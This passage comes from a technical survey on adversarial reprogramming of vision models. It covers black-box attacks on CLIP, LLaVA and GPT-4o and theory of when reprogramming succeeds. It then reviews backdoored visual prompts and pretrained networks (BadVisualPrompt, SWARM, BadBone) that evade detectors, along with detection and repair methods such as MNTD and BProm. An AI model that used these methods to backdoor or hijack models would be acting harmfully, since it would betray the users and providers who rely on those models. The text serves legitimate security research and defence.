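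Li and colleagues prove that, after training, the whole output side of their method reduces to a single linear classifier on CLIP's image features. Their method is therefore close to the linear classifiers that Bahng and colleagues treated as the alternative to reprogramming. Both leave CLIP's weights fixed, but the accuracy of Li and colleagues' method no longer measures what changing the input alone can achieve.

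### Black-box services in 2026

Direct black-box reprogramming does poorly on newer general-purpose models. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, with 16 training images per class. The paper compared BAR with BlackVIP, a 2023 method that uses a local network to generate a separate prompt for each image. The targets were LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images; OpenAI's GPT-4o; and a Clarifai classifier with a fixed list of labels.

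| Method | LLaVA | GPT-4o | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 40.1% | 59.4% | – |
| BAR | 34.1% | 59.1% | 68.1% |
| BlackVIP | 39.4% | 60.1% | 72.1% |
| White-box program | 91.3% | – | – |
| AReS, using a local copy | 73.1% | 87.2% | 83.2% |

On GPT-4o, BAR cost $72 and BlackVIP $101, including classifying the test images, and neither changed accuracy much. On LLaVA, both reduced accuracy. The Clarifai classifier, which works more like the networks of 2018, could still be reprogrammed directly.

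The white-box result for LLaVA shows that a good program existed and that the black-box methods failed to find it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to the model's robustness, and give an example in which it mentioned the pattern added to a picture of a flower and still identified the flower's main features. Their scoring method may also have contributed. They asked the models to write down a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class, and a tiny change to the program may leave those numbers unchanged or alter them at random. Either would make the estimated gradient useless.

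GPT-4o was already old by 2026, so these results don't show what would happen with the newest models. But an adversarial program is also less necessary with models that can follow written instructions. Inception V3 couldn't simply be asked to count squares. GPT-4o classified 59.4% of the satellite images correctly when it was told in writing to do so.

With CLIP as the black box, direct reprogramming improved accuracy modestly but took many queries. Average accuracy across ten datasets was 57.2% without a program, 61.4% with BAR, 62.9% with BlackVIP and 74.4% with a white-box program. BAR needed about 613 million queries in total and BlackVIP 754 million.

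Zhang and colleagues' method, AReS, moves the search from the service to a local network. The attacker sends each training image to the service once, which takes 160 queries for EuroSAT. They then train a single layer on top of a freely available local network so that its outputs match the service's. Finally, they train an ordinary white-box program for the local network, which they use from then on instead of the service. This cost about $0.30 with GPT-4o. On CLIP, AReS averaged 65.4% accuracy with about 20,000 queries.

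The 87.2% in the GPT-4o column is therefore the accuracy of a reprogrammed local network, and GPT-4o never receives a program. An attacker who uses AReS gets some information from the service's answers but uses none of its computing after the first 160 queries. This is closer to copying a model than to the theft of computing that Elsayed and colleagues had in mind.

Much of the accuracy also comes from the local network. With CLIP as the service, AReS reached 85.7% on EuroSAT, but a program for the local network alone reached 70.6%. When the service returned only its top label instead of probabilities, AReS reached 70.7%, so the queries added almost no accuracy.

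A weak local network can make AReS less accurate than using the service directly. On a dataset of 101 kinds of food, CLIP alone classified 85.9% of images correctly and AReS 68.8%. Even a white-box program for CLIP lowered accuracy to 81.6%. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a version that checks whether AReS or the unmodified service works better and uses that one, which raised average accuracy across the ten datasets to 69.3%.

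## When reprogramming works and when it fails

A network's original training affects how easily an attacker can reprogram it. To find out how much, Elsayed and colleagues gave their six network designs random weights and tried to reprogram them to classify MNIST digits.

| Network | Accuracy, trained on ImageNet | Accuracy, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.53% | 45.39% |
| Inception V4 | 96.46% | 18.61% |
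| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.44% | 11.35% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.34% | 10.32% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.64% | 17.56% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 94.96% | 93.25% |

Two of the random networks did barely better than guessing, which gives about 10%. Training clearly helps, but it isn't strictly necessary, since one network, ResNet V2 50, did nearly as well with random weights as with trained ones.

Elsayed and colleagues suspected a simple cause, such as badly scaled random weights, which can make signals grow or fade from layer to layer. They could not tell whether no good programs existed for these networks or their search had missed them.

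### One program for many images

An early explanation came from Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*. They treated the loss as if it were linear in the program. Let $\delta$ be the program, with every value between −1 and 1, and let $g_i$ be the input gradient for the $i$-th new-task image, counting only the pixels that the program covers. Then

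$$L(\delta) \approx L(0) + \delta^\top g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i$$

Each program value $\delta_j$ changes the loss by $\delta_j g_j$. The best choice is −1 where $g_j$ is positive and 1 where it is negative, which lowers the loss by $|g_j|$ either way. The best program and the reduction it achieves are therefore

$$\delta^* = -\text{sign}(g), \qquad L(0) - L(\delta^*) \approx \sum_j |g_j| = \lVert g \rVert_1$$

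The reduction grows with the number of pixels in the program, because the sum has more terms. It also grows when the images' gradients agree, because opposite signs cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues measure agreement with the gradient alignment:

$$r = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert_1}$$

The denominator is the average reduction if each image had its own program, as in an ordinary adversarial example. So $r$ is the share of that reduction that remains when all images must use the same program.

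Suppose the program has two pixels and there are two images, with gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Lowering the first pixel reduces the loss on both images, while any change to the second reduces the loss on one image by as much as it raises it on the other. The average gradient is $(1, 0)$, so a shared program lowers the loss by 1. Separate programs would lower it by 2 for each image, so $r = 0.5$. In general, $r$ is 1 only if no pixel's gradient is positive for one image and negative for another. The paper's statement that orthogonal gradients are enough for $r = 1$ is incorrect, since the two gradients here are orthogonal.

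Zheng and colleagues then tried 14 reprogramming tasks with three networks: EfficientNet, the older AlexNet, and a small convolutional network. One of the datasets consists of handwritten Chinese digits in ten classes. Some of the results were:

| Original task | New task | Network | Accuracy | $r$ before optimisation | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
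| ImageNet | MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST | Chinese digits | Small network | 45.3% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Chinese digits | MNIST | Small network | 19.1% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| None (random weights) | MNIST | AlexNet | 20.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Similarity between the original and new tasks did not help. When the new task was reading handwritten digits, networks trained on photographs did far better than networks trained on another kind of handwritten digit. The three AlexNet rows with MNIST as the new task show this most clearly, because the design and new task are the same in each. Training on ImageNet raised accuracy from 20.5% to 90.1%, while training on Chinese digits raised it by just over one percentage point.

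Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best when the new task is simple and the network has learned a complex function. Even a large network can learn a simple function if its training data are few and easy, and they trained on only 7,000 images of Chinese digits. Their results fit this explanation, although they did not measure how complex each network's function was.

Program size mattered less than the formula suggests. Shrinking AlexNet's frame from 224 pixels across to 64, less than a tenth of the area, lowered its accuracy on MNIST from 90.1% to 76.5%.

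### Does alignment predict success?

Across the 14 tasks, the correlation between accuracy and alignment after optimisation was 0.98. Alignment before optimisation had no significant correlation with accuracy, mainly because of the two networks trained on Chinese digits. Their alignment before optimisation was by far the highest, above 92%, but reprogramming failed on both.

Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after optimisation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. An attacker who already has the finished program can measure its accuracy directly.

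High accuracy might even cause high alignment, rather than the reverse. Images that the network classifies confidently and correctly have gradients close to zero, so they barely affect $r$. Suppose 1,000 images have unrelated gradients of similar size. The gradients mostly cancel, and $r$ is about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3%. If a good program leaves only 25 images with sizeable gradients, $r$ is about $1/\sqrt{25}$, or 20%, even though those gradients agree no better than before. The measured values span a similar range, from 3.4% to 21.1%.

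The high gradient alignment before optimisation in the failed cases probably arose because the networks, without a program, gave nearly all new-task images the same label or one of a few. The gradients for different images then push down the score of the usual label, but differ in which label they raise in its place. Lowering that score can greatly reduce the loss without making the network any better at the new task. For example, if a network gives every digit the same label with 99.9% probability, the average loss is about 8.2. A program that makes all ten labels equally likely lowers the loss to 2.3 but leaves accuracy at 10%.

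The linear approximation does not distinguish such a program from a useful one. It is exact only when the loss is linear in the program, and it is most plausible for nearly linear networks, where a program can do little more than shift a threshold. Reprogramming depends on the curvature that the approximation omits. The account explains why it is harder to find one program that works for many images than one perturbation for a single image, but it does not predict which networks an attacker can reprogram.

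A more recent theory, from *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (Chung, Fan and colleagues, 2025), also links success to the original network. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a model's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in its trainable values. The measurements for all pairs of training inputs form a matrix. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is large, training can adjust the output on each input almost independently of the others. The paper proves that the training loss is at most $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$ times the loss of a model that always outputs zero, where $\sigma$ sets the strength of a penalty on complicated solutions. With $\lambda = 9\sigma$, for example, the training loss is at most a tenth of that model's loss.

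Under further assumptions, a larger smallest eigenvalue for the original network guarantees a larger one for the reprogrammed network, so the performance of the two should be correlated. This held in experiments with VGG and ResNet networks, but not with plain convolutional networks, which violated one of the assumptions. Another assumption cannot be checked in practice. Chung and colleagues varied the depth of the original networks but not how long they had trained, so their results do not separate the effects of training and design.

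### Why random weights can be enough

Englert and Lazić proved that some networks with random weights can be reprogrammed almost perfectly. Their networks have one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units and an input with $d$ values:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j^\top x)$$

The weights $w_j$ come from a normal distribution, and each $a_j$ is positive or negative with equal probability. The new task has two classes, centred on opposite corners $\phi$ and $-\phi$ of a high-dimensional cube. Each example starts as the corner for its class, and then the sign of each coordinate is flipped with probability $\tfrac12 - \tau$. The task gets harder as $\tau$ approaches zero. The data are a rough model of MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

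In the proof, each hidden unit is either helpful or unhelpful. A helpful unit pushes the score up when it responds to $\phi$, or down when it responds to $-\phi$. An unhelpful unit does the opposite. Since the program $p$ is added to every input, it changes the input to unit $j$ by the fixed amount $w_j^\top p$. Englert and Lazić choose $p$ to make this amount zero for helpful units and strongly negative for unhelpful ones, so the unhelpful units are nearly always inactive.

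A network with three inputs and three units shows the construction. Let $\phi = (1, 0, 0)$ and take

- $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ with $a_1 = 1$
- $w_2 = (-1, 1, 0)$ with $a_2 = -1$
- $w_3 = (2, 0, 1)$ with $a_3 = -1$

The first two units help separate the classes, but the third makes the score on $\phi$ wrong. That score is 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, while the score on $-\phi$ is 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, which is right. The program $(0, 0, -2)$ lowers the input to the third unit by 2 and leaves the first two units unchanged. The scores become 1 and −1, so the network gets both classes right.

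The attacker has to satisfy $k$ equations, one per unit, with $d$ program values. This is nearly always possible if $k$ is no larger than $d$, so the theorem requires a hidden layer no wider than the input. The theorem also limits the new-task data. If $k$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, for instance, the length of the inputs must grow more slowly than $d^{3/4}$, or they would reactivate the silenced units, and $1/\tau$ must grow more slowly than $d^{1/4}$, or the task becomes too hard. Within such limits, the expected accuracy approaches 100% as $d$ increases.

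The theorem covers two simple classes, but *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result for networks whose weights are random and fixed. If the hidden layer is wide enough, training only the biases, the constants added to each hidden unit's input, is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The proof also works by switching units off, so that the remaining units resemble a network trained for the task. In an experiment with 32,000 hidden units, one set of random weights handled seven image datasets, with separate biases for each. Accuracy on most of them was similar to that of fully trained networks.

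A frame around a small picture affects the first layer only by changing its biases. If the frame has at least as many values as the layer has units, and each unit has its own random weights, an attacker could set every bias freely. Williams and colleagues' theorem would then apply to reprogramming too. An ImageNet-sized frame has more than 100,000 values, which is enough for a layer of 32,000 units. But real pixels have a limited range, which may rule out the biases the attacker needs. The widths in the proof are also far larger than those that worked in the experiment. In a convolutional network, the units share weights, so the attacker cannot set their biases one by one.

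### How training can prevent reprogramming

Englert and Lazić's other main theorem describes trained networks that resist reprogramming. The training data must be orthogonally separable, meaning that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product (they point in broadly similar directions) and any two with different labels do not. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps, unlimited training time, and certain conditions on the starting weights.

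Under these conditions, every hidden unit either becomes negligible relative to the others or turns towards one of two directions, $v_+$ for the positive class and $v_-$ for the negative. The network therefore ends up behaving like one with only two hidden units, however many it has. In the simplest case, the two directions are opposite and equally strong. The network then becomes linear, because $\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(-u) = u$, and a program can only move the threshold.

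More generally, suppose the chosen output mapping makes the new task run against the difference $v_+ - v_-$. Then the accuracy is at most

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, e^{-2d\tau^2\cos^2\alpha}$$

for every possible program, where $\alpha$ is the angle between $\phi$ and $v_+ - v_-$. With 784 inputs, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\cos\alpha = -0.5$, the limit is 51%. The task itself is easy, and a linear classifier with the right weights would almost never make a mistake on it.

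For any one task, however, the theorem rules out only one of the two output mappings. In the linear case, an attacker whose program gets everything wrong can get everything right by swapping the two labels. The result therefore restricts attackers who must choose the output mapping before they know which one suits the task. Englert and Lazić did not test this result experimentally.

Englert and Lazić tested random networks and found a probable reason for Elsayed and colleagues' poor results. The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network, the mean starts at 0 and the variance at 1, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 images of random noise through each network to record realistic values, and left all the weights random. They also enlarged each digit to the full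 size of the input and blended it into the program with a weight of about 4.6%.

Five of the six networks classified MNIST with 88.8% to 91.8% accuracy, and ResNet-152V2 reached 72.0%. Inception V3 reached 90.2%, twice its 2018 figure. EfficientNet-B0 reached 91.8%, whereas Zheng and colleagues got only 11.8% from an untrained EfficientNet. Part of the improvement came from the blending method, since surrounding the digit with a frame gave less reliable results.

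For handwritten digits, much of the benefit of training seems to come from well-scaled signals rather than from what the network learned about photographs. But MNIST is an easy test, since a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels gets about 92% right. Reprogramming accuracy was lower in several cases on Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, two harder datasets in the same format. Englert and Lazić did not test CIFAR-10 photographs, where learned features should matter more. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a large current model.

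### Reachable labels and relabelling

Ye, Chen and Liu give the most general theory so far in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (November 2026). They assume that the attacker sees only the network's top label, not its scores, and they divide the attack into two steps. First, the input transformation determines the list of original labels that the network gives to a set of new-task inputs. Then the output mapping relabels that list. A list is reachable if some input transformation can produce it.

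For the two-unit network $|x-p|-1$ from earlier, we can count every labelling that reprogramming can produce. On the inputs 0, 2 and 4, its programs can produce four lists of labels, three with a single minus, which can be in any position, and one with no minus. The output mapping can keep or swap the two labels, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 labellings, all of the possible ones. With a fourth input, 6, the programs can produce five lists, which gives 5 × 2 = 10 labellings, so reprogramming cannot produce 6 of the 16 possible ones.

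For $m$ inputs, let $\Pi_{\text{reach}}(m)$ be the largest possible number of reachable lists, and $\Pi_{\text{relabel}}(m)$ the largest number of ways to relabel any one of them. The number of labellings an attacker can produce is at most the product of the two. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a program and output mapping learned from $n$ examples have an error rate within

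$$\eta + 4\sqrt{6}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log \Pi_{\text{reach}}(2n) + \log \Pi_{\text{relabel}}(2n) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the best rate that any program and mapping could achieve. Here $\eta$ is the amount by which the learner missed the lowest possible error on its own training examples.

For an added program with $p$ values and a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, the logarithm of the number of reachable lists grows at most like $p(L+1)\log m$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best error rate, an attacker therefore needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the sum of two terms, one proportional to $p(L+1)$ and one for the flexibility of the output mapping, in examples. This estimate does not depend directly on the number of weights. Ye and colleagues also constructed a family of two-class tasks for which no learning method can succeed with substantially fewer examples.

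As with the theory of poisoned examples, the general bound is far too loose to use in practice. A frame around an MNIST digit in Inception V3 has about 266,000 values. Even ignoring the logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing until an attacker has more than 25 million examples, yet MNIST's 60,000 training images are enough to reprogram the network.

Even the best program and output mapping may do worse than the best possible classifier. Ye and colleagues split this gap into two parts that add up to it exactly. The first, information loss, occurs when the network gives the same original label to inputs from different new classes, because no relabelling can then separate them. The second, relabelling restriction, occurs when the original labels separate the new classes but the attacker's output mapping is not flexible enough to use that separation.

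Several of the earlier failures fit this description. Bahng and colleagues' swapped labels for cats and dogs are a case of relabelling restriction, because a better mapping solved the problem. The networks trained on Chinese digits look more like a case of information loss. Zheng and colleagues estimated that better label pairs would fix at most three of the ten digits, since the networks gave most images the same few labels. The black-box attacks on LLaVA failed because of the search instead, which corresponds to $\eta$ in the bound.

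Ye and colleagues illustrated the two kinds of loss with a network trained on upright MNIST digits that revealed only which digit it recognised. The new task was to tell odd from even digits in images turned by 90 degrees. The input transformation either did nothing or could rotate every image by the same multiple of 90 degrees. The output mapping either had to split the digits at a single threshold or could assign each digit freely. With 3,200 examples, the error rates were:

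| Input transformation | Single threshold | Any assignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 39.8% |
| Four rotations | 36.1% | 1.0% |

With both kinds of freedom, 50 examples were enough to reach an error of 1.0%. In the other three cases, going from 50 examples to 3,200 lowered the error by only three to five percentage points. More data cannot restore a distinction that the network's labels have lost, or make a threshold separate odd from even.

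Two untrained networks stayed near chance in the same test, with error rates of 43.6% and 50.8%. This is consistent with Englert and Lazić's result, because their programs could change every pixel, while these attackers could use only four rotations. The result for a network therefore depends on which input transformations the attacker may use. Calculating the information loss for a realistic program would require searching through all possible programs, so it is easier to use the theory to explain a failure than to predict one. Ye and colleagues have also not worked out explicit rates for transformers, the design behind most current large models.

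### Two kinds of capacity

Both attacks exploit flexibility in the network, but of different kinds. A backdoor attacker acts during training, while the weights can still change, so the relevant kind is Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity, which depends on the different weights that a class of models allows. Reprogramming targets a single network whose weights are already fixed, and the relevant kind is reachability, which depends on the different programs that network can be given.

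A model can have room for many backdoors and still be almost impossible to reprogram. The earlier linear classifier with 100 unused pixels has room for at least 100 backdoors, but a program can only move its threshold. If 100 new-task inputs are ranked by score, the threshold can fall in at most 101 places. Even if the attacker can also swap the labels, the program can produce only about 200 of the $2^{100}$ (roughly $10^{30}$) possible labellings.

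The opposite case is a finished nonlinear network that nobody will train again. A model class containing only this network has zero memorisation capacity, because training on poisoned data cannot produce different weights. An attacker may still be able to reprogram the network for many tasks. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that, as an input moves along a path, the number of different output patterns a network produces can grow exponentially with its depth. The attacker needs one of these patterns to match the new task.

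A backdoor has to share the network's weights with the correct behaviour on clean inputs, so it has less room when the clean data use every direction. An adversarial program does not have this constraint, because it is absent when the network does its original task. Long training on easily separated data can leave very few functions that a program can reach through the finished network's inputs. Such training does not remove the room for a backdoor, because poisoned data could have led it to different weights.

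## Backdoors in reprogrammed models, and reprogramming as a test for backdoors

Reprogramming leaves a network's weights unchanged, but the program still has to be trained, and an attacker can poison its training data. The backdoor is then in the program, while the network stays clean. An attacker can also backdoor the network itself so that benign programs later trained on it inherit the backdoor.

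### A poisoned program on a clean network

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, studied the first case with an attack they call BadVisualPrompt. A user wants to adapt a public network to a new task but can't afford to train a program, so they send labelled images to a service that trains one for them. A dishonest service adds a small black-and-white patch to the corner of 5% of the images, gives them the attacker's label $y_t$, and trains the program $p$ on the mixture:

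$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\, L\big(f(x+p;\theta),\,y\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in P}\, L\big(f(\tau(x)+p;\theta),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

The notation is the same as in the earlier backdoor formula, but training now changes $p$ and leaves $\theta$ fixed. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the poisoned examples.

The program was a 30-pixel border, the same kind that Bahng and colleagues had used. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

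| Network | Clean accuracy, honest program | Clean accuracy, poisoned program | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.99% | 54.75% | 99.94% |
| BiT-M | 61.91% | 62.45% | 100.00% |
| ResNeXt, trained on Instagram photos | 64.22% | 63.07% | 99.50% |
| CLIP | 92.94% | 92.95% | 99.99% |

On satellite images and photographs of house numbers, the attack success rate was also above 99.5%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 3.2 percentage points. With a clean program, the networks gave the attacker's label to only 9% to 11% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images. That is about what chance would produce with ten classes, so the trigger has no special effect on the network without the poisoned program.

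The two-unit network with the score $|x-p|-1$ shows how this is possible. Suppose the input 0 should get the label − and the input 2 should get +. The attacker's label is −, and the trigger subtracts 3, which turns 2 into −1. These are the scores under two programs:

| Input | $p = 0.5$ | $p = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x = 2$ with the trigger | 0.5 | −0.5 |

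Both programs classify the clean inputs correctly. Under the first, the trigger has no effect on the score of the input 2, but under the second it lowers that score by 2 and changes the label. This can't happen in a linear model, where a trigger changes the score by the same amount under every program.

The trigger's position matters here, though it hardly does in ordinary backdoor attacks, because the program and the trigger have to interact inside the network. In one series of tests, Huang, Zhao and colleagues moved the trigger from the border towards the centre of the image, and the attack success rate fell from 84% at a distance of 26 pixels to 18% at 54 pixels. CLIP was the only network on which a trigger in the centre still worked well. This is probably because the other three are convolutional networks, whose early layers combine only nearby pixels, while this version of CLIP is a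 transformer, which can connect distant parts of an image from the first layer. An attacker can partly overcome this by training the trigger together with the program, which raised the success rate of a central trigger to 62% on ResNet-50 and to more than 92% on the other networks.

### Finding and removing a poisoned program

The user receives only the program, so they can't search the training data for poisoned images. Huang, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested detectors that treat the network and program together as one model. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each label and looks for one that is unusually small. At its recommended threshold, it missed too many poisoned programs on the three convolutional networks and raised too many false alarms on CLIP. In about half the cases, its classification did not match the trigger it had reconstructed. For example, it once located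 the trigger correctly but still classified the model as clean.

MNTD, which trains a classifier on the outputs of many models already known to be clean or backdoored, did much better. Studies usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, while MNTD scored 1.0, and 0.995 when the triggers were in positions that its training had not covered. A small network given only the program identified every poisoned program.

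Both detectors needed about 60 example programs for training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues consider them impractical because a user who can train 60 programs doesn't need the service. That is true for a single user, but an auditor or online marketplace could train a detector once and use it for many customers.

The detector that takes programs as input relied on the whole border in clean programs, but on only a few small regions in poisoned ones. These regions did not overlap with the trigger's position, which suggests that a poisoned program does not store the backdoor as a copy of the trigger.

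Another detector, STRIP, tests whether the model's prediction for a single image stays the same when other images are laid over it. It let through at most 1.35% of the triggered images. But when the attacker accepted a weaker backdoor on ResNet-50, with a 62% success rate, STRIP let through 87%.

Attempts to clean the program were less successful. Setting its faintest pixels to zero weakened the backdoor only when it also ruined the accuracy of the three convolutional networks. CLIP kept its accuracy even with the whole program deleted, because it can classify CIFAR-10 images from the class names alone. Deleting the program removes the backdoor completely, but this is only practical for users whose model is accurate without it.

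Since these 2023 results, researchers have studied similar backdoors in learned prompts for CLIP and related models. These prompts consist of tokens that accompany the class names, not of pixels. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which a small added network generates the tokens separately for each image. The attacker trains only this network and leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged, so detectors that examine the encoders cannot find the backdoor. The image encoder represents triggered and clean images similarly, but the tokens generated for triggered images form a tight cluster that steers the classification.

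For each label, Jindal and colleagues instead search for a faint pattern that makes the model assign that label to unrelated images. They flag the model if this is much easier for one label than for the others. Their detector classified 47 of 50 models correctly and had an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. It needs white-box access and about 1,000 unlabelled images. Further training on correctly labelled images containing the reconstructed pattern brought the attack success rate below 10%.

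Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, tested whether a backdoored prompt can spread from one medical image model to another. It often could, but success varied with the dataset and the direction of transfer. To repair a model, they learned a new prompt from a small set of clean images and pushed it away from the backdoored one. This reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than blurring or compressing the images. It worked without changing the model's weights, which is consistent with the backdoor being in the prompt.

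A provider who runs the model can turn such a backdoor on and off. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with SWARM, an attack on vision transformers. The prompt is a set of learned tokens inside the model, and one extra token activates the backdoor. With this token, the model gave the attacker's label to an average of 97.9% of triggered images across 17 datasets. Its accuracy on clean images was 60.0%, compared with 61.5% without an attack. Without the token, the model classified 60.8% of triggered images correctly, almost as many as clean ones.

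The trigger does nothing without the token, so a customer who tests the service while the token is absent will find nothing. Yang, Bai and colleagues ran their detectors without the token, so the poor detection scores they report result from the provider's control over the model and are not evidence that the detectors are weak. They also tried two repair methods that retrain the prompt on clean data, but the attack success rate stayed above 96% with the token present.

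### A poisoned network under honest programs

A user can avoid BadVisualPrompt by training their own program. This precaution doesn't help against BadBone (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *BADBONE*), which puts the backdoor in the pretrained network. A dishonest provider publishes the network, and each victim trains a program for it on clean data.

The attacker has to backdoor the network before the victim's program exists. They therefore train a stand-in program on data similar to the victim's and then adjust the weights with that program in place, so that the reprogrammed network obeys the trigger. The same training includes clean images from both the new task and ImageNet, to keep the network useful. Attacker and victim used separate halves of each new-task dataset, and the trigger was a small white square. For ResNet-50, the results were:

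| New task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, original network | Clean accuracy, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

The backdoored networks were much better at the new tasks than the original network, because the attacker had already trained their weights on clean images from those tasks. This partial fine-tuning makes them attractive to a victim. But their accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to about 72%, which a victim could notice by comparing it with the published figure for ResNet-50.

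The attacker needs a good idea of what the victim will do. When Yang, Wen and colleagues prepared a ResNet-18 with STL-10, a set of photographs with classes similar to CIFAR-10's, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97.6% of the time. Clean accuracy was 54.2%, almost the same as the original network's 54.1%. When they prepared it with photographs of faces, the attack succeeded 79.3% of the time, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.5%, too low for anyone to have used the network. They also assume that the victim uses the output mapping the provider recommends. Choosing a different one would be an easy precaution, but they do not measure how well it works.

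BadBone's trigger rule is in the weights, but Yang, Wen and colleagues say that it takes effect only when a program is also present. When they gave the backdoored network ImageNet photographs with the trigger but no program, it assigned the attacker's label to only 0.10% of them, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

The test both removed the program and replaced the new-task images with ImageNet photographs, which weakens this evidence because the backdoor may depend on either. Some of the reported numbers also look wrong. The backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified 28.0% of ImageNet images without the trigger, but its reported error rate with the trigger is 24.16%, the same as the original network's. A trigger is unlikely to make a network more accurate, so these may be the original network's results entered twice. The backdoor does work with programs that differ from the attacker's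 stand-in. On ResNet-18, it succeeded 97.3% of the time when the victim trained a patch instead of a border.

Yang, Wen and colleagues tested six defences on networks prepared for CIFAR-10, including versions in which the trigger only had to cause an error of any kind. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which both try to reconstruct the trigger, classified all six networks as clean. For MNTD, they trained 50 classifiers. At least 98% of them flagged each of the two BiT-M networks, but at most 6% flagged either ResNet-18 network. For the two ResNet-50 networks, 2% and 40% did.

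The other three defences try to remove a backdoor. NAD, which retrains the network on clean data, left the attack success rate on ResNet-50 at 99.1% and lowered new-task accuracy from 91.0% to 81.7%. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy to 13.9%. CLP, which prunes the parts of a network that react too strongly to changes in the input, removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%.

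Yang, Wen and colleagues count CLP as a failure because of this loss, but the original ResNet-18 reached only 54.1% on the same task. For the new task, at least, the result looks more like a success, because CLP removed the backdoor and most of the extra accuracy that came with it, and left the victim with about the accuracy a clean network would have given.

### Reprogramming as a detector

Reprogramming can also help a defender. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test networks for ordinary backdoors. The method, BProm, is based on the idea that a backdoor makes a network harder to reprogram.

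A network represents each image as a point in a feature space, and images with the same predicted label occupy one region of it. A working trigger has to move images from every other region into the region of the attacker's label, so in a backdoored network that region borders all the others, which it normally would not. This distortion should make reprogramming harder, because reprogramming has to fit the classes of a new task onto the existing regions. Huang, Chen and colleagues call the mismatch "class subspace inconsistency".

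Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were backdoored and then reprogrammed for another task. Accuracy on the new task was 32.9% when the backdoor had one target label, 24.3% with two and 23.4% with three. For networks trained on traffic signs, the figures were 27.1%, 19.9% and 19.9%. Accuracy also fell as the poison fraction rose. With Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, accuracy was 53.0% at a poison fraction of 5% and 39.9% at 20%.

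These results fit the hypothesis, but every network in these comparisons had a backdoor. The results suggest that a more extensive backdoor does more damage, but they don't show how much accuracy a clean network would lose if it were backdoored. Accuracy can also be low without a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues' networks trained on Chinese digits had not been attacked, yet they were nearly impossible to reprogram.

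BProm therefore compares the suspicious network with others whose history the defender knows:

1. The defender trains several shadow models, which are stand-ins for the suspicious network, on a small amount of clean data from its original task. Half of them also get poisoned examples.
2. The defender trains a program for each shadow model so that it performs an unrelated new task, such as classifying STL-10 photographs. They do the same for the suspicious network, using a search that needs only black-box access.
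3. The defender runs the same new-task images through all the reprogrammed shadow models and collects the output probabilities. With these, they train a meta-classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.
4. The meta-classifier then judges the suspicious network from its outputs on the same images.

MNTD also uses shadow models and a meta-classifier, but without reprogramming. It needs examples of many kinds of backdoor, while BProm needs only one kind because different backdoors should distort the regions in similar ways. MNTD used 256 shadow models, and BProm needed only 20. Training BProm took 4.8 hours for ResNet-18 on one graphics card. The AUROC for Blend on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.000 to 0.874 with 10 shadow models and to 0.667 with two.

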